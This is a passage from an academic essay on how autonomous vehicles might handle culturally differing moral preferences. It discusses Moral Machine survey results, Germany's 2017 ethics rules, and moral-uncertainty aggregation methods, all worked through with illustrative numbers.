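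Asking people to answer as neutral observers may not solve the problem. In the six online studies, observers answered much like passengers. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the many frequent car users in their samples, and they expect surveys of the American public to overrepresent the passenger's view. A country with more drivers could then seem less concerned about pedestrians than its neighbour only because fewer of its respondents walk.

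Some preferences are robust. Across the whole Danish experiment, participants tended to save the larger group and to favour the side that included a child. But in both the Danish study and the Moral Machine, participants had to choose one side or the other.

The preference for the young weakens considerably when people may also choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray gave some of their participants that option, and Paulo and colleagues report the results. Among those forced to choose, 96.1 percent preferred a car that saves children over one that saves the elderly. Among those offered equal treatment, 22.2 percent chose children and 77.3 percent chose equality. The equality option may have been more attractive because it was the only one that did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study with 843 Americans. There, 38.8 percent chose to save the young and 61.1 percent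 still chose equality. In the same study, 81.6 percent wanted the car to save more lives rather than fewer, although they could also choose equal treatment.

Paulo and colleagues note that "equality" could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random, so it is not entirely clear what these people wanted. Participants might well reject random choice if they saw that it often kills the larger group. Still, the evidence that the public wants to save more lives is stronger than the evidence that it wants to save the young. Before relying on any regional preference, designers should ask people to answer from several roles, give them time to think, and include a clearly worded option for equal treatment.

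### How to sort the disagreements

Even if a preference survives such checks, it may be wrong for any vehicle to act on it. Rights are a good place to start, because a preference they rule out stays ruled out no matter how many people hold it or why.

**Preferences that rights exclude.** Moral Machine respondents spared people of higher status about two thirds of the time. A car that acted on this preference would steer towards a homeless person to protect an executive, and so make people who are already badly off more likely to die. The designer can test a rule by asking whether she could defend it to the person who bears the extra risk without implying that this person matters less, which is close to what political philosophers call public justification. The status rule fails this test. Citing the executive's contribution to the economy doesn't rescue it, because that defence implies that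 a less useful person's life is worth less. The preference is stronger in the Southern cluster than in the Eastern one, but the designer should give it no weight in either.

Some disagreements rest on facts or institutions. Awad and colleagues suggest that people tolerate jaywalking more in countries that are poorer or have weaker institutions, because they see more rule-breaking and weaker punishment. Suppose the man on the narrow street has stepped off the kerb against a red signal. If the planner discounts the risk to people responsible for the danger by more than 20 percent, his risk of 0.005 counts as less than the child's 0.004, and the car turns towards him.

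Whether he deserves the discount depends partly on the street. If the signal works and he only had to wait a few seconds, he is responsible for at least part of the danger. If the signal has been stuck on red for a week and the next crossing is a kilometre away, he had little choice. A designer could use the same principle in both places, discounting only danger that a person could reasonably have avoided. That principle could still produce different settings, and the vehicle would need information about local crossings to apply it.

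Institutions probably don't explain all of the disagreement about jaywalking. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* compares the five countries that the consultancy KPMG ranked as most ready for autonomous vehicles. It suggests that a rule that disadvantages jaywalkers would be well received in the Netherlands and Singapore but might anger people in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Broken signals are unlikely to explain that difference. To separate the causes, a designer could ask people in each country about a pedestrian who ignores a working signal with a safe crossing a few steps away. If answers still differed between countries, the disagreement would be at least partly about values.

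**Disagreements about values.** People can accept all the figures for programs A and B and still disagree about which program is better. One person may think that cyclists and passengers should share the benefits of automation equally, while another thinks that a carmaker owes more to the people inside its cars. Unlike the preference for executives, neither view obviously denies that anyone's life counts. Regional preferences have the best claim to influence the design in disagreements of this kind, and the designer may also be unsure which view is correct.

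Age is the hardest case to classify. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist and member of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, rejects any choice between a child and an older person based on age. He appeals to human dignity in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM. On this view, age belongs in the same category as social status.

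The main argument for treating age differently is that everyone who grows old was once young. If a rule favouring the young were in force throughout their lives, it would protect them early on and put them at greater risk later, whereas a rule favouring executives would never help most people. But because autonomous vehicles are new, a person in their seventies today would face the added risk without having had the rule's protection as a child. The argument is therefore weaker for the first generation of vehicles than for later ones.

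A designer could reasonably either count disagreements about age or exclude them. Where the law prohibits distinguishing people by age, the age factor has to be 1, whatever a local panel says. Elsewhere, she can treat the panels' factors of 1, 1.2 and 1.8 as a disagreement about values, as long as she remembers that some people regard any factor other than 1 as a violation of rights.

### What official texts already exclude

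Germany settled the question of age early, in June 2017, when a commission appointed by the federal transport minister published 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). Rules 7 and 9 cover several of the choices in the Moral Machine. The table compares these two rules with the worldwide AMCEs.

| Choice | Preference in the survey | German rules of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
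| Humans or pets | Humans (0.58) | Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property |
| More or fewer people | More (0.51) | Rule 9 says general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable" |
| Young or old | Young (0.49) | Rule 9 prohibits the distinction |
| Higher or lower status | Higher status (0.35) | Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features, but does not name status |
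| Fit or unfit | Fit (0.16) | Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by physical constitution |
| Women or men | Women (0.12) | Rule 9 prohibits the distinction |

Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, which is in some tension with its suggestion that reducing the number of injuries may be acceptable. One way to reconcile the two is to let designers choose a general policy that lowers everyone's expected risk, but not let the vehicle select particular people to sacrifice for others. The commission's Rule 8 supports a cautious reading, since it states that decisions between one life and another depend too much on the actual situation to be programmed in an ethically unquestionable way.

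Rule 9 may not cover the narrow street, because it applies to unavoidable accidents and the vehicle there will almost certainly hit nobody. But an age factor in the cost function would also operate in unavoidable crashes, so a cautious manufacturer would set it to 1 in Germany. The car then takes path A, towards the child. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. In this case, the explanation would be that path A carried less risk and that the designer refused to give the man's life less weight.

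Rule 9 does not seem to forbid every use of age. Under the commission's fifth rule, vehicles should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. A car that slows down near a child because children sometimes run into the road uses her age to predict her movements, before any accident is unavoidable. It is less clear whether a car may consider frailty. The same impact is more likely to kill an older person, so a planner that estimated harm accurately might take age into account without valuing anyone less. But the ban on distinctions by physical constitution appears to rule this out once an accident is unavoidable.

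Official texts differ in legal force as well as content. The commission's rules were advice to a minister. Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, is binding. Like the commission's rules, it forbids weighting lives by personal features when the vehicle can't avoid endangering one person or another. Paulo and colleagues still consider Germany's regulation of dilemmas ambiguous. The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) contains non-binding recommendations from an independent expert group. An international standard such as ISO 39003, which covers ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles, binds a manufacturer only where a law or contract requires it.

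A legal ban settles what a manufacturer may sell, but people can still argue that the law should change. Harris thinks the survey ignores existing law. He cites the English case of two shipwrecked sailors who were charged with murder in 1884 after they killed and ate their cabin boy. Paulo and colleagues answer that laws can be immoral and that democracies can change them. They also point out that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas regulators of autonomous vehicles set general rules in advance for situations that are bound to recur.

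Respondents in Western countries, as elsewhere, favoured the young, yet the German rules forbid cars to act on that preference. Germany's position therefore does not follow from the preferences of its moral cluster. The clusters differ only in how strongly they favour the young, whereas the German rules reject age as a factor altogether. A government in the Southern cluster could adopt the same ban despite its citizens' stronger preference, and a government in the Eastern cluster could allow cars to consider age despite a weaker one.

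The German texts can't show whether official positions elsewhere differ in the same way as the clusters. A manufacturer that also sells in Japan and Brazil can't infer their rules on age from the survey and has to check them, including any international vehicle regulations those countries apply.

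## Expressing cultural disagreement as moral uncertainty

Where the law allows a vehicle to take age into account, the designer still has three panels that name different factors. She could adopt the view she finds most convincing and program the vehicle as if that view were certainly right. In 2017, Bhargava and Kim proposed instead that autonomous vehicles be designed to account for uncertainty about which moral view is correct, and Kyle Bogosian proposed the same for intelligent machines in general.

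In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) trace Bogosian's proposal to the failure of earlier projects. Researchers had tried to build machines on a single moral theory, such as deontology (an ethics of duties and prohibitions) or consequentialism (which judges actions by their results), and never overcame the disagreement between theories. A manufacturer can't wait for philosophers to settle that disagreement, but if it builds software that takes several theories into account, it can ship a vehicle now and still respect the range of values people hold.

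Martinho and colleagues also credit Bogosian's framework with avoiding the need to compare moral theories' values on a common scale, because it treats the theories like voters. That is true only of voting methods that use rankings alone. The core formula in Martinho and colleagues' own version is a weighted average of numerical scores, which requires a common scale.

Calling a machine "uncertain about morality" means that its software, or the designer's spreadsheet before the software exists, contains several ways of scoring the options and a weight for each, which does not require the machine to experience doubt.

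### Options, views and scores

The set-up has four parts. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, write it compactly, following MacAskill and colleagues:

- a set of options, A
- a set of moral views, T
- for each view t and option a, a number t(a), which is the option's choiceworthiness according to that view
- for each view t, a credence c(t) between 0 and 1, with all the credences summing to 1

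In the running example, the designer considers three values for the factor that multiplies a child's risk. Option N gives a child no extra weight (1.0), option M a moderate extra weight (1.2), and option L a large one (1.6). She scores each option under three moral views, which she names after the clusters. The scores are illustrative.

| Moral view | N (1.0) | M (1.2) | L (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
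| Eastern | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Western | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Southern | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Each option is a policy covering every street the vehicle will drive on. On the narrow street, N and M both send the car along path A, towards the child, because the tipping point there is 1.25. If the man's risk were only 10 percent higher than the child's, M would send the car towards him and N would not. N and M can therefore receive different scores under the same view, even though they choose the same path on the narrow street.

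A credence measures how likely a moral theory is to be true, and a score measures how strong the theory's reasons are for or against an option. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) describes advocates of moral hedging as weighing both. The designer might think the Southern view unlikely to be correct and still accept that, if it is correct, N is a serious mistake. She would then give the view a low credence without making N's score under that view any less severe.

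Many moral views don't come with numbers. MacAskill and colleagues treat theories that only rank the options separately from theories that also measure the distances between them. Absolute prohibitions are even harder to score. Szabo and Modgil point out that a theory with an absolute ban on torture may give it a negative score ten times larger than a consequentialist theory would. The view that any distinction by age violates human dignity raises the same difficulty. This view differs from the one labelled Eastern, which gives a moderate age weight 6 points out of 10. A designer who takes the dignity view seriously has to either add a fourth row to the table and decide how low its scores for M and L should go, or remove both options before she starts.

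### What a credence of 0.4 could mean

Suppose that 40 percent of the people in the manufacturer's markets hold the view labelled Eastern. It seems natural to give that view a credence of 0.4. Martinho and colleagues explicitly redefine the credence of a theory as the share of the population that holds it. Szabo and Modgil also use credences as a proxy for such shares.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, provides a way to test this step by distinguishing compromise solutions, which take people's views as inputs to a fair settlement, from epistemic solutions, which treat them as evidence of the moral truth. A third kind applies a moral theory and largely ignores who disagrees with whom. The same 40 percent has a different role in a compromise solution than in an epistemic one.

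If popularity is evidence, 40 percent support almost never justifies a credence of 0.4. Suppose there are only two views, the designer starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, and 600 of 1,000 people favour the first. Suppose also that each person answers independently and has a 51 percent chance of being right. Each answer then multiplies the odds by 0.51/0.49 in one direction or the other. The 400 answers for the second view cancel 400 of the answers for the first, which leaves 200:

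(0.51 / 0.49)^200 ≈ 3,000

The odds favor the first view by about 3,000 to 1, so the view that 40 percent hold gets a credence below 0.001. If people are right only half the time, both credences stay at 0.5. If a shared prejudice makes each person slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the minority view is almost certainly correct. Real answers are also far from independent, because people in the same culture grow up with the same stories, schools and traffic. The credences therefore depend on how reliable and how independent people's moral judgments are, which the survey doesn't measure.

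The percentage of affected people who hold a moral view makes more sense as a share of influence than as an estimate of how likely the view is to be true. If 40 percent of them hold a view, it seems fair to give that view 40 percent of the say. Newberry and Ord (2021) compare moral uncertainty to a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. A designer who starts from population shares instead assigns delegates by how many people hold each view, which is more like an election.

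The designer can find out which kind of number she is using by asking what would make her change it. A strong new argument against counting age should lower her credence in the Southern view, but it would not by itself reduce the influence owed to the view's supporters. If a million of those supporters changed their minds for no good reason, that influence would shrink, but her credence should hardly change.

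Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation from social aggregation. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option into one evaluation. In the running example, this happens within each row, where considerations such as protecting the young and treating people equally together produce the Western scores of 4, 10 and 5. Social aggregation combines different people's judgments, which happens between rows if the weights are population shares. Baum and Slavkovik also define an average over uncertain facts and uncertain moral views, in which each weight is a probability. The formula still gives a result if population shares replace those probabilities, and that result will look like an estimate of what is right.

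Their main claim is that social aggregation can't replace moral reasoning and only moves it somewhere else, often out of sight. Someone still has to decide who has standing, how to represent and weigh people's views, and which procedure to use. Standing is difficult to decide for the age factor because children have the most to gain from a larger factor, but few of them answer surveys. Pedestrians who never buy a car also bear the consequences as much as owners do.

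Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing provides neither enough epistemic justification nor enough political legitimacy for morally controversial outputs, according to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a notice from their research group, MINT. The epistemic objection seems right for the Moral Machine, given how easily an imagined role or a deadline changes people's answers. The legitimacy objection is fair against a company that downloads survey data and calls the result democratic. It has less force against a regulator that sets the shares after a public debate and answers to voters for them.

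For a vehicle sold to the public, giving each moral view a share of influence looks easier to defend than treating a view's popularity as evidence for it, but general principles don't settle the choice. In an earlier poster of the same title, Robinson lists possible grounds for choosing, including procedural justice, closeness to the moral truth, mutual acceptance and safety, and argues that each could support either kind of solution.

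### Which clusters get how much weight

A designer who has decided to divide influence into shares still needs a rule for setting their sizes. The table compares three rules, using illustrative figures for population and respondents.

| Rule | Eastern | Western | Southern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each cluster | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Population (1,300, 400 and 300 million) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
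| Survey respondents (0.3, 1.4 and 0.3 million) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

With the scores in the running example, a weighted average favours N under the population rule and M under the other two. How influence is divided can therefore determine which policy the manufacturer installs, even when everyone accepts the scores.

If each cluster gets equal weight, a culture's influence depends on where researchers cut the tree diagram that defines the clusters. If they had cut it a little lower and split the Western cluster in two, the two halves would together have half the total weight instead of a third, although nobody's opinion had changed. Equal weights might still appeal to someone who thinks that cultures deserve equal standing, as states have one vote each in the United Nations General Assembly, but states differ from clusters in having governments that can speak for them.

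Weighting by population treats people equally, which is a better principle, but a large cluster can then permanently outvote the others on every question. The designer must also choose whether to count residents, people who walk along the roads where the vehicles drive, or customers, which could give quite different shares.

Weighting by respondents is hard to justify. The country with the most respondents in the Moral Machine would count more than 4,000 times as much as the one with the fewest, largely because the website reached more people there. A larger sample estimates a country's opinion more precisely, but it doesn't make that opinion more likely to be right or more deserving of influence. Weighting by respondents is also the easiest rule to adopt by accident, because pooling all the answers applies it automatically.

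A designer could instead weight the views by the quality of the arguments for them. This makes sense only if credences express how likely a view is to be correct. The Moral Machine recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so she would have to find the best arguments for each option elsewhere. For N, she might cite equal respect for every person. For L, she might cite the longer future a child stands to lose, or the point that everyone who grows old was once young. Where an argument's supporters live does not affect its quality, so her calculation would no longer use the clusters. Her upbringing will affect which arguments she finds strong, so it would help to have people from other places check her assessment.

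The first three rules also pretend that everyone in a cluster holds the same view.

### Estimating moral views from choices

A latent class model assumes that a population contains a few groups with different priorities, without specifying in advance who belongs to which. The analyst finds the group sizes and priorities that make the observed choices most likely.

Martinho and colleagues applied this method to a 2017 experiment in which 99 Dutch car commuters each decided whether to support or oppose 16 proposed national transport schemes. Each scheme would raise or lower car tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year, and traffic deaths by 5 a year. The researchers settled on three classes. The table shows how many points a scheme loses in each class for raising an item. A scheme gains the same number for lowering that item.

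| Class | Share | Car tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 0.14 | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Want-it-all's | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| Efficient | 0.22 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Suppose one scheme lowers tax and travel time but causes more injuries and deaths, while another raises tax and travel time but causes fewer. The financially-driven class prefers the cheap, fast scheme by 3.8 points, and the efficient class prefers it by 3.3. The want-it-all's prefer the safe scheme by 4.1. Weighted by the class shares, which sum to 1.01 because of rounding, the safe scheme scores about 1.4 points higher.

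Martinho and colleagues then compared two imaginary AI systems that make transport policy. One, which they call morally certain, used a single set of weights for the whole population, and the other used the three classes. The two systems ranked the 16 original schemes identically. They chose differently in 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of schemes, or 1.7 percent. The schemes in those 85 pairs were nearly tied, with scores within about 0.15 points of each other.

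The small difference is no surprise once one writes out the algebra. In this model, a class's score for a scheme is a sum of weights multiplied by consequences. An average of such sums is another sum of the same form, whose weights are the averages of the class weights:

average weight for tax = 0.14 × 2.56 + 0.65 × 0.97 + 0.22 × 1.02 ≈ 1.21

The same calculation gives about 0.61 for travel time, 1.44 for injuries and 1.07 for deaths. A system with only these four weights and no classes would rank the schemes exactly as the "uncertain" system does. The 85 disagreements arise because the weights estimated in the two statistical models differ slightly, and they would have nothing to do with uncertainty at the moment of decision. Martinho and colleagues suggest trying scores that are not simple sums, such as a rule that forbids certain trade-offs, and uncertainty could matter more there.

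Still, unlike the average, the classes show that the safe scheme goes against the priorities of roughly a third of the commuters, which a government might want to know before it builds the road. For age dilemmas, the method could separate people who always spare the young from people who ignore age, and it would probably find both kinds in every cluster. A designer could then base her shares on how many people hold each view, wherever they live.

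A standard statistical criterion favoured four or more classes, but Martinho and colleagues kept three because more would have been hard to interpret. The smallest class, with 14 percent of the commuters, also shows why it is risky to treat a population share as a credence. Its members' choices responded clearly only to car tax. They arguably deserve 14 percent of the say over a national road scheme, but nobody should assign a 14 percent probability to the theory that only car tax matters morally.

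Martinho and colleagues see no clear-cut answer about which system should prevail when the two disagree. They generally favour the one with several classes, partly because it explains the commuters' choices better. That makes it a better description of what the commuters wanted, but the commuters could all have been morally mistaken.

### Credences that change with the situation

So far, each view has had one credence for all situations. Szabo and Modgil argue that a single credence ignores too much. Surveys ask about simplified scenarios, while a deployed machine may lack time to calculate, know little about the consequences, or meet a situation that no rule anticipated. In their vehicle example, set in a one-way tunnel, survey respondents say that the car should swerve into the wall to avoid killing three pedestrians, even though this would probably kill its passenger. In the real tunnel,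 the car could also slide along the wall, with some risk of injuring the passenger and seriously injuring the nearest pedestrian. Sacrificing the passenger seemed required when there were only two options, but with this third option it looks like more than morality demands. Szabo and Modgil think that this should lower the credence in the utilitarian view that still recommends the sacrifice.

Their main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. The room on the left holds scarce insulin that could save many people later, and the room on the right holds an unconscious patient. The robot has time for only one. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but it rests on a hurried guess about how long a military blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of the utilitarian view when the robot evaluates the left room, and leave it alone when the robot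 evaluates the right one. Formally, they multiply each credence by a reliability factor g between 0 and 1, then rescale so that the credences sum to 1 again:

adjusted credence of view t for option a = α × g(a, t) × c(t)

α is the number that makes the credences sum to 1. If the utilitarian view starts at 0.6, a deontological view at 0.4, and the utilitarian view's factor for the left room is 0.1, the products are 0.06 and 0.4. Rescaling gives credences of about 0.13 and 0.87 for the left room, while the credences for the right room remain 0.6 and 0.4.

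When credences differ between options, the combined ranking can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer one option to another if every view does. In a variant of the hospital case, the robot's computing power is even more limited, and both views prefer the left room.

| Moral view | Score, left | Credence, left | Score, right | Credence, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
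| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. The two-level version follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the right room, so its score there is reliable and its credence for that room rises to 0.87. Because this view also generally gives higher scores, the right room ends up with the higher average, although both views rank it second. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen whenever the adjustment can produce any set of credences and the average depends on them, so the problem isn't specific to the numbers in this example.

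They regard the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In Simpson's paradox, a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department and still admit men at a higher rate overall, if more women apply to the departments that reject most applicants. The comparison explains the arithmetic well but does less to show that the robot should enter the right room. If act utilitarianism gave both rooms 4 extra points, the gap between its scores would stay the same, but the averages would become about 4.6 for the left room and 3.1 for the right. The robot's choice would change because of where a scale starts, which has no moral significance. If each view had the same credence for every option, adding 4 points to all of a view's scores could never change the ranking.

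A designer can avoid this problem and keep most of the benefit by letting credences vary between situations but using the same credences for every option within a situation. Weak Pareto then holds again, because an option that scores higher on every view also has a higher weighted average.

The designer should also check that a change in the situation is relevant to the moral question. Suppose that in heavy rain the vehicle's camera can't tell a child from a short adult. This changes the probability that the figure at the kerb is a child, and the designer can put that probability directly into the risk calculation. The rain is no evidence against the views that give children extra weight, so it is no reason to reduce the credence assigned to them. It would also be strange for the people who hold these views to lose influence each time it rained.

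### Credences for the running example

The designer gives the Eastern view a credence of 0.40, the Western view 0.35 and the Southern view 0.25. Like the scores, these numbers are illustrative and do not describe any measured population. They could represent how plausible she finds each view or how much influence she thinks its supporters should have, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

The scores exaggerate the differences found in the survey. Under the Eastern view here, ignoring age scores 10 points and a large age weight scores none. Survey respondents in all three clusters favoured the young, and we can't tell from their answers whether anyone prefers a factor of 1.2 to one of 1.6. The labels are shorthand for three moral views, and many people in Brazil will hold the one called Eastern.

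Some legal systems forbid age weights, at least when a collision is unavoidable. Under those systems, the designer has to remove M and L before looking at any score. Only N remains, so the scores and credences don't affect the choice.

Where all three options are lawful, she could follow the view with the highest credence and install N. But the other two views, with a combined credence of 0.60, both rank N last.

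## Averaging the scores of different moral views

An advantage of following the view with the highest credence is that the designer never has to compare scores across views. But if she had based the weights on a survey of mostly Western respondents, the Western view would have led with 0.70 and she would have installed M instead of N.

The rule's result also depends on how she counts views. Suppose she notices that the Eastern view comes in two versions, which agree about age but disagree about cyclists, and she gives each a credence of 0.20. The Western view now leads with 0.35 and the vehicle gets M, although nobody has changed their mind about age. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two versions count as one view only if the decision-maker is certain that they will never recommend different things. MacAskill and colleagues object that this divides real people's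 beliefs into many views with very low credences. Someone might have to follow a view with a credence of 2 percent even though 98 other views, each with 1 percent, reject its advice.

She could avoid the counting problem by choosing the option that is most likely to be best. That is N again, however she divides the Eastern view. But this rule, like the first, ignores how much is at stake according to the other views. In *Meta normativity*, Corrêa and de Oliveira give the example of Ana, who is choosing between a meat loaf and a cheese loaf. She has a credence of 0.3 that the lives of cattle matter morally and 0.7 that they don't. Under both rules, she should buy the meat loaf, even if her credences were almost equal. Yet buying it would be seriously wrong if cattle matter, and would only get her a slightly nicer meal if they don't.

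Both rules can also exclude a good compromise. If the designer were split evenly between the Eastern and Southern views, N and L would each score 10 on one view and 0 on the other, while M would score 6 on both. Neither view ranks M first, so neither rule would allow it to be chosen, even though it is the only option that avoids a score of 0.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The main alternative is to average each option's scores, weighted by credence, and choose the option with the highest average:

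expected choiceworthiness of a = sum over all views t of c(t) × t(a)

For the three age settings, this gives:

- N: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 5.40
- M: 0.40 × 6 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.40
- L: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25

The designer installs M. The Western view ranks it first, and the other two views find it tolerable.

MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts. Few people object when a planner multiplies the probability of hitting someone by the harm it would cause. In one of their examples, Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is factual, or about what makes something a person, which is moral. If the two kinds of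 uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

It can make sense to give a moral theory a probability of 0.4, despite the objection that the theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Whether the thousandth digit of pi is 7 is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't calculated it should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

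The analogy with collisions works only if the weights are credences. If they are shares of influence, the analogy gives the designer no reason to average. She would have to defend the average as a fair compromise between people, and those people might reasonably prefer a vote or a negotiation.

### Comparing one view's points with another's

By averaging the scores, the designer also assumes that a point on the Southern view is worth as much as a point on the Eastern view. If she had scored the Southern view from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 10, its ranking of the options would be the same, and M would still be six tenths of the way from the worst option to the best. But the averages would be 5.40 for N, 13.40 for M and 14.25 for L, so she would install L.

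If k is the number by which she multiplies the Southern scores, the averages of the two leading options are:

- M: 5.90 + 1.50k
- L: 1.75 + 2.50k

M and L have equal average scores when k is 4.15. She installs M if k is lower and L if it is higher. She therefore needs to know only whether the Southern view has more than about four times as much at stake as her original scores imply, not the exact exchange rate between the views.

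Some pairs of views share a natural common scale. MacAskill and colleagues compare two forms of utilitarianism that value human welfare in the same way and differ only over whether animals count, so saving a human life can serve as the common unit. If the designer's three views differ only about age, she could look for a similar unit, such as the number of extra injuries per year that would be acceptable under each view to replace its worst option with its best. If these numbers were 10 for the Eastern view and 50 for the Southern one (again illustrative), the factor of 5 would reflect a real difference in stakes, and averaging would rightly favour L.

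Thought experiments can give rough bounds on such differences. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries are obliged to give much of their income to the very poor, and MacAskill and colleagues ask how much would be at stake if he were right. It would clearly be wrong to let a child drown to save $3,200, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one-in-ten chance of rescue. At one in a hundred they are much less sure. They infer that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times. A designer could vary the risk to a child in the same way until a view's supporters had no preference between the settings.

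The method can fail even for two closely related views, and the standard example involves age. Utilitarians add up well-being, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who have had less of it. Suppose that a drug would give each of two 16-year-olds nine more good years, and that prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length in years. Saving the second person as well as the first is worth 9 points to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 point to a prioritarian. If the two patients are 64, it is still worth 9 points to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. The exchange rate between the theories nearly doubles, and nothing in either theory determines which rate is right. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons between theories are never possible. MacAskill and colleagues think this goes too far, because the comparison seems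 obvious in cases like that of the two utilitarians.

### Fanaticism

Even when the designer can compare the stakes, a view with almost no credence may determine the choice because its scores are enormous. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with another firefighting robot, in a burning residential building. The robot can see a collapsed person in the room on the right. The room on the left is closed, and there is a 50 percent chance that its four residents are inside. The robot has time for only one room.

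| View | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted average | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The utilitarian view favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. The deontological view includes an absolute duty to rescue anyone in evident danger, which Szabo and colleagues represent with very large numbers. These numbers outweigh the utilitarian scores in the average, so the robot enters the right room even though the utilitarian view has a credence of 99 percent.

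They call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever views and options one starts with, one can always add views with a combined credence of at most k that dictate the final ranking. They then prove how vulnerable each of four rules is to this.

| Rule | How it scores an option | When it is fanatical |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Average over all views | At any credence, however small |
| Maximin | Lowest score from any view, ignoring credences | At any credence, however small |
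| Trimmed mean | Average after dropping views with the most extreme scores, up to a credence of k at each end | Only at credences above k |
| Highest median | Middle score, counting each view by its credence | Never, for credences below 0.5 |

In the running example, the medians are 4 for N, 6 for M and 5 for L. Multiplying the Southern scores by 5 raises M's median to 10 and leaves the other two unchanged. M wins under this rule whatever the scale of the Southern scores.

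Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median has a serious drawback, because a view with a credence above 0.5 always determines the result, however high the stakes are according to the other views. With the weights from the mostly Western survey, the Western view alone would determine every answer, just as it would if the designer followed her favourite view. Szabo and colleagues suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise. Trimming 10 percent at each end would change nothing in the running example, because every view has a credence of at least 0.25. They also don't specify what counts as a low credence. If the Southern view has a credence of 0.25 and its large scores lead the designer to install L, one person may call that fanaticism and another may think she has responded properly to a serious concern.

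### Giving each view an equal say

When the designer cannot compare the views' scales, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores so that every view has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread. She can do this by standardising each view's scores, as Awad and colleagues did with the countries' AMCEs. This means subtracting the view's mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The Eastern scores of 10, 6 and 0 have a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 4.11, so N's score becomes (10 − 5.33) / 4.11, or 1.14.

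| View | Credence | N | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| Western | 0.35 | −0.89 | 1.40 | −0.51 |
| Southern | 0.25 | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Weighted average | | −0.18 | 0.59 | −0.41 |

M wins whatever the scale of the Southern scores. Multiplying those scores by 5 also multiplies their standard deviation by 5, so the rescaled scores stay the same.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed an alternative, which is to give every view the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to views that put almost everything at either extreme. In their example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as bad as that outcome, so she may not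 lie to a murderer at her door even to save her family. Equalising the variance instead reduces the ban's influence, because variance depends on all the options, not only the best and the worst.

They also argue more generally that equal standard deviations give views with equal credence equal influence. A view that scored every option equally would have no influence on the decision. The further a view's scores are from being all equal, the more the view can change the result, and for a given set of options this distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

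But giving each view equal influence can erase real differences in stakes. Suppose supporters of the Southern view gradually came to think that age hardly mattered, until their scores were 5.00, 5.06 and 5.10. Rescaling would turn these back into exactly the scores in the table. The view would keep its full influence until its supporters became completely indifferent, and then lose all of it at once. MacAskill and colleagues raise this kind of objection themselves against treating variance as the true measure of how theories compare. They recommend the method only where there is no fact about which view's stakes are higher.

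The effect is extreme when there are only two options. If a regulator banned L, each view's preferred option would score +1 and the other −1, so the option with more credence behind it would always have the higher weighted average. A view on which N is slightly better would count as much as one on which N is a grave wrong.

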